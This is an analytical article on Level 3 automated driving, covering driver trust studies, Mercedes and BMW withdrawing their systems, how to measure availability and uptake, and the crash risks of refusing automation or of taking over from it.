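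Participants activated the system a little more than five times each. It stayed on for 3.2 minutes on average, ranging from about 30 seconds to 28 minutes. If that average is per activation, a typical participant had about 15 minutes of automated driving, split into periods too short for watching a film. The researchers chose the road and the hours to suit the system, so ordinary owners probably have fewer chances to use it.

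Participants filled in Jian's trust scale and an acceptance questionnaire just before and just after the drive. All scores in the table run from 1 to 7.

| | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (positive statements) | 4.84 | 6.12 | 1.5 |
| Mistrust (negative statements) | 2.55 | 2.03 | 0.6 |
| Expected usefulness | 4.00 | 6.29 | 2.2 |
| Belief in one's ability to use the car | 4.96 | 5.44 | 0.4 |
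| Intention to use such a car | 5.60 | 6.03 | 0.5 |

The last column gives recalculated effect sizes. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues call every significant change a strong effect, but the effect sizes they list match the standard deviations of the individual changes. For intention to use, they list 1.15, whereas their own formula gives about 0.5, a medium effect. That change was also barely significant (*p* = .048) and would not remain significant after correction for the nine acceptance scales they tested. Trust and expected usefulness clearly rose, but it is less certain that the drive made people keener to use the car, partly because they were already keen.

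The interviews after the drive are more informative about use. Twenty-eight of the 30 participants called the system practical or comfortable. But participants also found the low speed and the early switch-off before roadworks too restrictive for regular use, although the article does not report how many. People can therefore rate usefulness highly and still have a poor opinion of this particular system, because the questionnaire covered things such as reaching a destination quickly and safely, not whether 60 km/h is enough.

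Nine of the 30 participants felt unable to turn away from the driving because they believed they had to monitor the car. They expected to be able to turn away after more practice. Because the sample is small, the true share of similar drivers who feel unable to turn away could be from about 17% to 48%. All 30 said they felt safe, ten of them only after a short while, so at least some people kept watching without feeling in danger. Four participants found the drive as strenuous as driving by hand because they monitored the system and its surroundings. The article's abstract overstates this finding by presenting it as the general impression.

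The study cannot show how many drivers would refuse the system. The purpose of the trip was to use it, and the participants came from a pool of volunteers at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Their trust was above the middle of the scale before they started, and their anxiety averaged only 1.87. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues suspect that people who dislike new technology tend not to sign up. There was no comparison group, and a supervisor filmed the participants, who may have wanted to sound positive. Nobody measured gaze, so the count of nine participants who kept monitoring relies on what they reported.

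Some participants also did not understand why the system switched itself off or refused to start. They were told that the road section was unsuitable, but not why. Drivers who cannot predict when the system will be available may stop looking for chances to use it, which to an observer would look the same as distrust.

### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew their systems

Carmakers sold the first Level 3 systems as a way to win back time in traffic jams. BMW had also hoped to be early but postponed its system in June 2021 over safety concerns (Fortune, 2021). Mercedes began taking German orders for the S-Class and EQS in May 2022 (Wessling, 2022, *Mercedes rolls out Level 3 autonomous driving tech in Germany*). The first American customers received their cars in spring 2024. They could activate the system only in heavy daytime traffic, below 40 mph, on freeways in California and Nevada that Mercedes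 had approved in advance (Fortune, 2024). In Germany, Mercedes later raised the system's speed limit from 60 to 95 km/h (Gallardo, 2025, *The 2026 Mercedes S-Class Comes With Major Autonomous Driving Update*).

| System and market | Top speed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot, Germany | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | €5,000 to €9,000 |
| Drive Pilot, California and Nevada | 64 km/h (40 mph) | $2,500 a year |
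| BMW Personal Pilot, Germany | 60 km/h | €6,000 |

The German price for Drive Pilot comes from 快科技's Chinese news report *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), and the other two come from the market analysts at ABI Research.

The price of an hour of free time depends on how long the system is available. If an American owner commutes on 220 days a year and the system is available for ten minutes each commuting day, that gives about 37 hours a year at roughly $68 an hour. With 30 minutes a day, the price falls to about $23 an hour. Someone who trusted the car completely could still decide that $68 an hour is too much to pay for reading email in a jam.

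Mercedes presented the facelifted S-Class in January 2026 without Drive Pilot, and GTspirit's *2026 Mercedes-Benz S Class* (2026) noted that even the German version no longer had the system. BMW also left Level 3 out of the facelifted 7 Series. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand for Level 3 was too low to make it profitable. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW cited weak demand again in November but is keeping the technology in development. Stellantis had shelved its system in 2025 before selling any.

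Mercedes representatives have contradicted one another about the company's plans for Level 3. Early in the year they told WardsAuto that engineers were working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. In June, Georges Massing of Mercedes told the industry adviser Jürgen Dickmann that the company was not giving up on Level 3 and would have a faster version within a few years (Dickmann (2026)). In November, however, technology chief Jörg Burzer said that Mercedes would concentrate on Level 2 and then go straight to Level 4, which he expects in production cars only after 2030. Burzer's remarks are the most recent. He made them to the magazine Road & Track, but this account comes from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进得“太超前*.

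Their explanations of the withdrawal agree more closely. Burzer said that the system had been of very limited use at launch, and that being first with a technology does not guarantee that it meets customers' needs. Massing said that feedback had been very positive but that customers wanted the system to do more. None of these executives blamed distrust. They would have some reason to avoid the subject, since it is easier for a carmaker to promise a faster system than to admit that customers are afraid of the current one.

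Massing's feedback also came from people who had bought the system or at least tried it. Someone who distrusts automation is unlikely to pay €6,000 for it, so Mercedes probably did not hear from the most distrustful drivers. Weak demand fits both explanations, because the people who didn't buy the system include some who would not use it and others who would like to but rarely could.

A manufacturer can also drop a product that its owners like because of costs. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the value for customers and the American rules, under which certification is done state by state. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites rising costs and changes among suppliers. S&P Global describes an early system, priced at €6,000 to €7,000, as having limited utility and "regular deactivation". It is unclear from that phrase whether the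 car or the driver was switching the system off, and we would need to know this to choose between the explanations.

The withdrawals are therefore good evidence that the first systems offered too little for their price, but weak evidence about trust. Other carmakers expect more capable systems to sell. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off driving from 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, and Volkswagen is working on Level 3 for the Chinese market. These plans show what the companies think customers want, but not how drivers will use the systems.

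Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that handles lane changes, junctions and traffic lights in town but requires constant supervision. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that some Californian owners will get early access in December 2026 and the rest of the United States will follow in spring 2027. Strong sales of this system would not prove that drivers had trusted Level 3, because a distrustful driver gives up less to a Level 2 system, where the driver still has to watch the road.

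### What Level 2 use adds

Far more people own Level 2 cars than Level 3 cars, so there is much more evidence about their everyday use. This evidence can help explain why people turn automation on, but it is much less useful for judging whether they would be willing to look away from the road when the rules allow it.

The evidence is mixed on whether usefulness or trust matters more. In the Tesla study near Berlin, use of the automation was more closely related to its perceived usefulness than to trust. A survey of Level 2 car owners by Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues favours trust. Owners said they switched the automation off mainly because they did not trust it or because driving was fun, and rarely because they were bored or sleepy.

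Nordhoff and colleagues also fitted a structural model, a set of equations that estimates several relationships at once. Drivers with more trust were more inclined to do other things while the automation was on, whereas feeling safe had no significant effect of its own. Some of this link may be circular, because the survey's trust section includes questions about other activities. Most of the respondents also used the automation every week, so we can learn little from their answers about drivers who never turn it on.

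Field studies show how drivers change with practice. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). By the end of the month, drivers with a Volvo that combined speed control and lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they were at the beginning.

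Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) found a similar contrast between two groups in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity. Drivers who owned cars with both functions were nearly twice as likely to be distracted when the functions were on as when they were off. Drivers who had borrowed such cars for a few weeks were less likely to be distracted with the functions on. The groups differed in more than experience, since owners had chosen to buy the technology. This contrast is therefore weaker evidence than the change Reagan and colleagues observed within the same people.

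If drivers drift into other activities even at Level 2, where they are not supposed to, some of the watching on a first Level 3 trip probably fades too. This supports the nine Darmstadt participants who expected to let go with practice. But these studies measured behaviour only while the automation was on. A driver who tried it twice, disliked it and never used it again contributes almost nothing to such data, so the average can drift towards distraction while a group of distrustful owners goes on driving by hand. (Whether the distraction leads to crashes is a separate matter.)

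### Logging availability, uptake and switch-offs

To find out which explanation holds for a given group of drivers, a researcher should split use into two parts:

*share of driving time with the system on = availability × uptake*

Availability is the share of driving minutes in which the driver could have activated the system. Uptake is the share of those minutes in which it was on. Limited operating conditions reduce availability, and distrust reduces uptake. A carmaker that counts only activations or total hours of use cannot tell these two effects apart.

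Measuring uptake requires a record of when the system was available but off, which an ordinary car may not keep. UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder to store each activation and deactivation, how the driver ended the automation, and any takeover request, but not when the system becomes available. A researcher therefore needs the carmaker's help or has to log the signal that tells the driver the system is ready.

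Few people will hand over control for 40 seconds, however much they trust the car, so short periods of availability need separate treatment. The researcher can calculate uptake for all periods and again for those longer than three or five minutes. If uptake is low in the short periods and high in the long ones, the system's limits are a likelier cause of the low uptake than distrust.

Availability also depends partly on the driver. Drive Pilot needed a vehicle ahead and a speed below its limit, so a driver who pulled into a faster lane made the system unavailable. An impatient or distrustful driver could therefore appear to have had few chances to use it. Researchers can use traffic data for the same road and time to work out how often the system would have been available in the slow lane, and should report that figure next to the logged availability.

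The log doesn't record why a driver switched the system off, so a short on-screen prompt at the end of the trip should ask about each switch-off. The answers can include doubt about the system, enjoyment of driving, wanting to go faster and leaving the motorway. Drivers who never activated the system have no switch-offs to explain, so the prompt should also ask about a random selection of the longer periods when it was available but they didn't use it. For those periods, the answers should include "I didn't notice it was available".

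The two explanations lead to different results in such data:

| | The system is too limited | Drivers distrust the system |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Low | May be high |
| Uptake in long periods | High | Low |
| Usual reasons for switching off | Wanted to go faster, or the car requested a takeover | Doubted that the car would cope |
| Effect of wider operating conditions | Minutes of use rise at least as fast as available minutes | Minutes of use rise little |

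Mercedes could have run the test in the last row when it raised the limit to 95 km/h in Germany, by comparing the same owners before and after the update. A driver who was comfortable at 60 km/h may not be at 95, so the result would need careful interpretation. A fall in uptake only at the higher speeds would suggest discomfort with the speed, and the log can show this because it can separate the minutes by speed.

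Low availability can itself reduce uptake, because a system that works for an hour a month is easy to forget. The same low uptake is therefore weaker evidence of distrust in a car that seldom offers automation than in one that offers it every day.

### A worked example

Ines, Jonas and Petra are invented drivers of the same car model. Each spends 1,200 minutes a month on motorways. Traffic on Ines's route usually flows freely, while Jonas and Petra sit in jams.

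| | Ines | Jonas | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| System available | 60 min | 600 min | 600 min |
| System on | 48 min | 48 min | 480 min |
| Availability | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Uptake | 80% | 8% | 80% |
| Share of motorway time with the system on | 4% | 4% | 40% |

Ines and Jonas look the same in a report of total use because each used the system for 48 minutes. But Ines used it for 80% of the time it was available, and Jonas for only 8%. If an update made the system available for 1,000 minutes a month and these rates stayed the same, Ines would use it for 800 minutes and Jonas for 80, so she would benefit far more from the update.

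The average uptake for Ines and Jonas depends on the method. Adding up their minutes gives 96 out of 660, or about 15%, because Jonas has most of the available time. Averaging their personal percentages counts both drivers equally and gives 44%. Neither figure describes Ines or Jonas, so a study with many drivers should show the whole spread of personal figures.

Jonas's low use of the system does not yet prove that he distrusts the car. He left the system off for 552 of the minutes when it was available. Suppose that 30 of those minutes came after he had switched it off, and the other 522 fell in periods when he never turned it on. The car prompts him for a reason for 20 of those periods. He says he doubted the car in 11, did not notice that the system was available in five, and thought the stretch was too short in four.

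Doubt then explains 55% of the periods he let pass, or about 287 minutes if the periods are of similar length. A campaign to build his trust could raise his uptake from 8% to at most about 56%, if it removed all his doubts and he then used the system in every one of those periods. Raising it further would take a clearer signal that the system is ready, or longer stretches on which it works. Because the estimate rests on only 20 answers, the true maximum could be anywhere between about 37% and 75%.

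If a camera in Petra's car showed her watching the road for 450 of the 480 minutes, she would have had half an hour of free time in a month, even though nothing seems wrong from her figures.

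## How to judge the safety of staying in manual control

Jonas, the invented driver in the last worked example, left his Level 3 system off for 552 of the 600 minutes in which he could have used it. Whether that made his month more dangerous depends on how his crash rate on those stretches compares with the car's. Drivers who never activate the system are the simplest case to judge, because they get no takeover requests and have nothing to override.

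### The cost of refusing

The calculation needs one distance and two crash rates:

*crashes avoided by handing over = distance driven by hand where the system was available × (manual crash rate − automated crash rate)*

A positive result means that refusing the system leads to more crashes than using it, and a negative result means fewer. Distance driven outside the system's operating conditions does not count, because the driver could not have used the system there.

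Suppose a carmaker has sold 100,000 cars and 16 in 70 owners, or about 22,900 drivers, never switch the system on. If each drives 10,000 km a year where the system is available, they cover about 229 million km by hand. Suppose too that drivers have 1.0 crashes per million km on those roads. The table gives the rounded yearly results for three invented crash rates for the automated system.

| Automated crashes per million km | Crashes driving by hand | Crashes after handing over | Effect of refusing |
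|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 229 | 114 | 114 more crashes |
| 1.0 | 229 | 229 | None |
| 1.2 | 229 | 274 | 46 fewer crashes |

The same refusal is a hazard in the first row and a precaution in the last.

Sixteen in 70 is the share of disbelievers in Avetisyan and colleagues' student sample, not an estimate for the population. If only one owner in 20 refused, there would be 25 extra crashes instead of 114.

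The 10,000 km is also a high estimate. At an average of 30 km/h in jams, Jonas's 600 minutes a month come to 3,600 km a year, which reduces the 114 crashes to 41. Ines's hour a month comes to 360 km a year, and a fleet of drivers like her would have about four extra crashes.

### Why nobody knows the Level 3 crash rate

The result depends mainly on the automated crash rate, which no public data supply for Level 3. Since 2021, the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with Level 2 automation or higher. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counted 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. Only four were labelled "L3 Prototype", which suggests they were test cars, not cars sold to customers.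 Espeland, who works for NHTSA, made no safety claims from the data. We can't judge whether four crashes is a good or bad record without knowing how far the cars drove.

The reporting system does not collect that distance. In a letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports from every company and to record the exact level of automation in use just before impact. The current field groups Levels 3 to 5 together. It also covers any crash in which the automation was on at some point in the previous 30 seconds, so a crash would still be recorded as automated if the driver had taken over 20 seconds before impact. This flaw matters most at Level 3, where takeovers are part of the design.

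Many of the records also describe trivial events. In a study of Level 4 vehicles, IIHS set aside a quarter of the incidents because they happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. It judged 78% of the rest to be less severe than the crashes people normally report to the police. When Drive Pilot went on sale, the European safety organisation ETSC called for an in-depth investigation of every collision involving a car with self-driving features (*Europe's first cars with Level 3 automated driving go on sale*, 2022). Such investigations would help explain individual crashes, but calculating a crash rate would still require the mileage.

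Even with good reporting, estimating the rate would take time. If the true automated rate were 0.8 and the manual rate were known to be 1.0, a fleet would need to drive about 77 million km before its record would be likely to rule out equal rates at the usual 95% level. The 77,000 or so willing owners in the example would drive that far in five or six weeks at 10,000 km a year each. At Ines's 360 km a year, they would need almost three years, so evidence accumulates slowly when the system is seldom available.

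### What insurers found for partial automation

There is far more evidence on Level 2, and it shows how easily crash comparisons mislead. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurance claims, reported early evidence that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes, but said it did not yet understand how.

IIHS (2024) found no clear evidence that Level 2 automation reduces insurance claims beyond simpler driver assistance. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction. Among BMW and Mini cars, the same claims were 13% lower with warning and emergency braking and 25% lower when the cars also had adaptive cruise control, but BMW's Level 2 system brought no statistically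 significant further reduction.

Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps that no motorway system could prevent, so a real benefit might not show up in them. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states, keeping only the types that Level 2 might prevent. Rogues with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer, which is about 17% below the rate with the simpler package.

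The apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was the same on slow roads, where drivers get little use from the system because below 37 mph its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Cicchino found that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. The headlights probably explain part of the apparent benefit.

Comparing Level 3 cars with ordinary ones would have the same problem, since people who pay thousands of euros for automation differ from other drivers, and their cars differ too. The manual rate in the formula should come from the same model on the same stretches of road, in similar traffic, with the system available but off. Even then, owners may switch the system on when the driving is easy, which would make it look safer than it is. Neither HLDI nor Cicchino could tell whether the Level 2 system was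 on when a car crashed, so their null results are also weak evidence of what happens while it is on.

### Why Waymo's record does not transfer

Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 cars that carry no driver, and their crash record is much better documented than that of any Level 3 car. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared them with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even scratches that most people would ignore, so the researchers read each report and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

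Putting that reduction into the formula would make refusing automation look very dangerous, with about 156 extra crashes a year in the example. But a Level 3 car, unlike a driverless Waymo, can hand control to a person who has been watching a film, so its crash rate has to include any crashes that follow the handover.

The roads also differ. Driverless Waymo cars did not use freeways in those years, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from the human figures too. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, and the most common type was an angle collision, often at a junction. The motorways covered by UN Regulation 157 have neither low limits nor crossing traffic.

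One company's record does not show how safe another company's cars are, even at the same level of automation. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise, a rival robotaxi firm, because the mileage data they needed were not public. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023. That year, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate, but 31 of the 64 crashed cars had no occupants to injure, whereas a Level 3 car always has at least one person on board. Waymo also had no fatal crashes in the study, but this is weak evidence that it is safer. Human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about every 45 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have had about a one in three chance of having none over the distance Waymo drove.

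### What estimates for motorways suggest

Without a measured rate, researchers have tried to work out which past crashes automation would have prevented. The German insurers' association (GDV) did this with claims from 2007 to 2013 for accidents that injured someone and cost at least €15,000. For each of the 346 motorway accidents involving a car, its researchers asked what would have happened if the car that caused it had been fitted with more technology. According to GDV's *Automated cars on motorways* (2020), emergency braking, lane keeping, blind-spot detection and adaptive cruise control would have prevented 21% of these accidents, and a Level 3 system that could change lanes and overtake would have prevented another 5%.

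The extra 5% is the relevant figure because a driver who refuses Level 3 can still use the assistance systems. Of every 100 accidents, 79 remain with assistance and 74 with Level 3, about 6% fewer. If the manual rate in the example already includes driver assistance, an automated rate of 0.94 means that refusing Level 3 leads to about 14 more crashes a year.

The calculation left out takeover requests in critical situations and tiredness caused by the automated ride. GDV thought these could cancel Level 3's safety gain entirely.

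Hi-Drive, a European research project, published a much more favourable estimate in November 2025, based on simulations of 33 kinds of traffic conflict. If automated cars drove 30% of the distance within their operating conditions, motorway accidents would fall by 16–17% compared with traffic in which every car has the mandatory assistance systems. Compared with today's traffic, they would fall by 18–19%, and fatal ones by 20%, according to Connected Automated Driving's *EU Flagship project explores the diverse impacts of automated driving* (2026).

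If accidents fell in proportion to the automated distance, 16–17% would mean an automated rate of roughly 0.45, and refusing automation in the example would lead to about 126 more crashes a year. The assumption of proportionality is only a rough guide, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

The two estimates differ ninefold mainly because they assume different cars. GDV's Level 3 system could not handle roadworks or motorway entrances, while the better-performing Hi-Drive cars had extras such as communication with other vehicles and the road. *ADF Impact Assessment* (Weber and Page, 2021) made a similar assumption for the earlier L3Pilot project, assessing mature functions instead of the project's prototypes. An owner deciding whether to use a first-generation system should put more weight on GDV's figure, although it is based on crashes more than a decade old.

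### Why a traffic-jam system saves few lives

Both estimates are for systems that work at motorway speeds. The first Level 3 cars on sale worked only in slow traffic, and even a flawless system limited to 60 km/h would prevent few deaths. When Mercedes-Benz announced its 95 km/h version, it aimed to reach 130 km/h by the end of the decade, but it has since dropped the system from its new models.

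Such a system covers little of the distance people drive. Weber and Page note that most driving on European motorways takes place in light traffic. Only 11% of the severe car accidents in the GDV database happen on motorways. A car at 60 km/h has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 130 km/h, so crashes at the lower speed are less likely to kill.

Serious crashes caused by traffic jams happen largely at the back of the queue, where drivers arrive at speed. In 51 of the 164 motorway accidents that cars caused, the conflict was with a stationary vehicle ahead. A jam system is not yet on at that point, because it needs slow traffic and a vehicle to follow. Emergency braking and adaptive cruise control do help, and GDV estimated that the assistance package would prevent 80% of the rear-end collisions that cars cause.

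Once the car is standing in the queue, the danger is that another vehicle will hit it from behind, which the standing car's automation cannot prevent. Of the 244 accidents in which a car was involved but not responsible, 79 were collisions of this kind.

Invented figures can give a rough upper limit on the deaths caused by staying in manual control. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, five of them in slow motorway traffic where the system would work. If one car in ten had a perfect system that its driver always used, it would prevent about one death every two years. If 16 in 70 of those drivers refused to use it, there would be about one extra death every nine years. Refusing could still lead to many minor crashes, so an analyst should run the formula separately for all crashes, for injuries and for deaths.

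### When the refusing driver is tired or distracted

A manual crash rate is an average over everyone who drives, including people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Teoh and colleagues consider it a fair benchmark for how people really drive, though comparing automation with how well a person could drive is also legitimate. A driver deciding whether to hand over control needs a third comparison, between the car and themselves in their present state.

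A survey by the National Sleep Foundation, an American health charity, found that 61% of US drivers had driven while sleepy and that nearly 35 million do so at least once a month. Walford (2026), in *61% of Drivers Has Driven While Drowsy, NSF Finds*, also reports that about 40% do not recognise the most basic warning signs, such as drifting out of the lane. The foundation cites an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate that drowsy driving causes one in five deadly crashes. These figures cover all roads, so they do not show how often drivers are sleepy where a Level 3 system would be available.

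Phone use is common too, and police records miss most of it. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) describes a comparison of nearly 17,000 crashes with data from safe-driving apps. Drivers used their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, but police noted phone use in under 1%. The phone figures include screens unlocked for navigation. They also do not show that phone use caused the crashes. That would require knowing how often the same drivers used their phones in 30-second periods without a crash. The app users volunteered for monitoring, so other drivers may use their phones more.

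The risk itself is harder to estimate. According to IIHS, looking away from the road for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. Drivers who use phones have a 240% higher crash risk than drivers who don't, according to a report from a road-safety association and a telematics company described in CollisionWeek's *Distracted Driving Study Shows 240% Crash Risk Increase* (2025). But that figure compares different people, and those who use phones at the wheel may be riskier drivers anyway; IIHS has found that drivers who speed are more likely to handle their phones. According to IIHS's *Distracted driving*, there is no reliable estimate of how many crashes distraction causes, and the evidence on just talking on a phone is mixed.

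#### How the driver's state changes the answer

Even a rough multiplier shows why an average crash rate misleads. Suppose the refusing drivers average 1.0 crashes per million km, but are sleepy or on the phone for a tenth of the distance and crash at 3.4 times their normal rate then. Their rate must be about 0.81 when they are alert and 2.74 when they are not. If the automated rate is 0.9, automation is safer than their average, but less safe than their driving when alert.

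| | Distance (million km) | Manual rate | Crashes avoided by handing over at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 206 | 0.81 | −19 |
| Sleepy or on the phone | 23 | 2.74 | 42 |
| Total | 229 | 1.00 | 23 |

On average, these drivers should hand over control to the system, which would avoid 23 crashes a year. They would avoid 42 if they drove by hand while alert and handed over only for the tenth of their driving when they are tired or distracted. Under these assumptions, it is sensible for a driver to refuse the system when rested in the morning and accept it when a message needs an answer, and the worst choice is to answer the message while driving by hand.

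Manchon and colleagues similarly suggest that distrust might be as dangerous as excessive trust in certain circumstances, such as when a sleepy driver keeps manual control. They raise this in their introduction but did not test it. It is plausible because a third of the motorway accidents that cars caused in the GDV data began with an unintended lane change, of the sort that tiredness or distraction produces. GDV estimated that Level 3 would avoid 27% of lane-change accidents, compared with 10% for the assistance systems.

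Drowsy drivers are a harder case than distracted ones. Someone who is typing can put the phone down when the car issues a takeover request, but someone who is falling asleep may not be fit to take over, and the 0.9 in the table would then be too low. Such a driver should stop and rest. Handing over to a Level 3 system is better than drifting across the motorway in manual control, but a sleepy driver is still not a suitable fallback. The disbelievers in Avetisyan and colleagues' study were also more open to handing over when tired than when bored, so some people who normally refuse the system may accept it when they may be unfit to take back control.

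### The case for refusing

A driver who refuses a Level 3 system today can point out that nobody has shown it to be safer than manual driving. GDV, whose member insurers pay for crashes, went further and recommended that people drive manually, with continually improving assistance systems, until Level 4 cars are on the market. Hi-Drive, whose simulations were more favourable to automation, also warns that new kinds of conflict can arise when an automated car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre. A driver who never hands over control cannot cause these conflicts but can still encounter them on the road.

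Uncertainty about the automated crash rate is not enough reason to refuse automation. Suppose a driver thinks the system will have either 0.5 or 1.2 crashes per million km, compared with 1.0 when they drive by hand. Handing over control would then either prevent 0.5 crashes per million km or add 0.2, so it lowers the expected number of crashes if the driver gives the lower rate a chance of more than two in seven, or about 29%. A driver who thinks the lower rate is that likely has no safety reason to refuse, even if they think the system will probably turn out worse than they are.

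The stakes for one person are small, however. Over 10,000 km a year, the difference between 1.0 and 0.5 crashes per million km is 0.005 crashes, or one crash in 200 years. An alert driver therefore risks little by waiting a year or two for better data. Waiting matters more across a whole fleet, and if every owner waited, the data would never arrive.

Drivers who refuse automation also stay in practice, which matters because a Level 3 driver has to take over when the system reaches its limits. Hi-Drive lists a decline in driving skills among the possible indirect effects of automation. It based this on a literature review and did not measure the decline, and it expected the indirect effects to be small to medium.

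How much practice a driver loses depends on how often the system is available. Ines would hand over 4% of her motorway time, nearly all of it in crawling traffic, and would hardly get rusty. Petra hands over 40%, and a system that worked at 130 km/h on every motorway could take over most of some people's driving. The argument for driving manually to keep up one's skills is therefore weakest for the traffic-jam systems that carmakers have sold so far, and would be stronger for the faster ones they have planned. A driver with a faster system could keep much of the benefit of practice by driving some trips by hand, preferably while rested and with the phone out of reach.

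## How to judge the safety of using the system without trusting it

Petra, the invented driver who watched the road for 450 of her 480 automated minutes, runs different risks from Jonas, who hardly used the system. She will receive takeover requests, and she can grab the wheel during a manoeuvre. The useful comparison for Petra is with a driver who trusts the same car and spends those 480 minutes watching a film.

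When a Level 3 car detects that it has reached a limit, it requests a takeover, normally at least ten seconds before the driver must act. A driver who can take over well in that time gains little from having watched the road beforehand. Watching the road matters most when the car makes a mistake without detecting it, because then it makes no request. To compare the two drivers, we need to know how well the film-watcher responds to a request and what Petra does when the car needs no help.

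### Where an NDRT costs time

A takeover has several stages. The timings below come from work by Zeeb and colleagues and by Large and colleagues, which Kinnear and colleagues summarise.

| Stage | Typical timing | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Within the first second | A request that the driver can only see, with no sound or vibration |
| Look up at the road | Under 1 second | Reading, and other tasks that hold the eyes |
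| Get hands and feet back | About 1.5 to 1.8 seconds to touch the wheel, and about 1.5 to reach the pedal | A phone, laptop or book in the hands, or a seat moved back |
| Decide what to do | No single figure | Anything that kept the driver from seeing the traffic |
| Stabilise the car | The first 3 to 5 seconds of manual driving | Having been out of the steering loop, with or without an NDRT |

The stages overlap, since the hands start to move while the eyes are still moving up, so adding the stage times does not give the total time. A non-driving-related task (NDRT) causes delay when it occupies something the driver needs, such as the eyes or hands.

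Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, combined the results of Level 3 experiments to estimate these delays. They expressed each delay as an effect size, the difference between two average times divided by the spread of individual times. Doing an active task instead of monitoring had an effect size of 0.66 across 12 studies. If takeover times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen busy driver would be slower than a randomly chosen monitoring driver about 68% of the time. The effect size was 0.63 for having to put something away and 0.33 for a visual task compared with a non-visual one. These effects overlap. Watching a film on a handheld tablet, for example, involves all three.

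*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared average times from 129 studies and also found that handheld devices and visual tasks slow takeovers. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that tasks that occupied the eyes, mind and hands caused more delay than tasks that left the hands free. By contrast, *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found that drivers with an auditory task took over about as fast as drivers with no task, so a podcast seems to add little delay.

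Auditory tasks can still be demanding. In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues had 42 drivers in a Guangzhou simulator do spoken tasks such as counting backwards from 3,000 in threes. Drivers who reported a higher workload were slower to take over, even though the tasks left their eyes free.

A small recent experiment adds little to this evidence. *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared music, videos and summarising the news aloud. Drivers took longest to take over after the news on the simulated motorway and after the video in town. But only 12 or 13 of the 18 drivers had usable times for each comparison. With 12 people, the reported effect of 0.50 between music and news gives a *t* of about 1.7, below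 the 2.2 needed for significance.

### Tetris, a film and a written summary

A test-track experiment by the same two researchers gives times in seconds, which, unlike effect sizes, can help show whether ten seconds is enough. In *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, Shi and Bengler (2022) put 36 members of the public in a car whose hidden driver imitated a Level 3 traffic-jam system at up to 60 km/h. Each participant spent about 15 minutes on each of three tasks before a takeover request.

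| | Tetris | Documentary film | Reading a text and typing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded takeovers | 30 | 31 | 33 |
| Average time | 5.74 s | 6.96 s | 6.78 s |
| Shortest and longest | 2.96 s and 10.60 s | 2.79 s and 11.94 s | 3.13 s and 14.63 s |
| Longer than ten seconds | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Most people regained control with several seconds to spare, but about one takeover in 12 took more than ten seconds, by which time a car built to UN Regulation 157 could have started its minimum risk manoeuvre.

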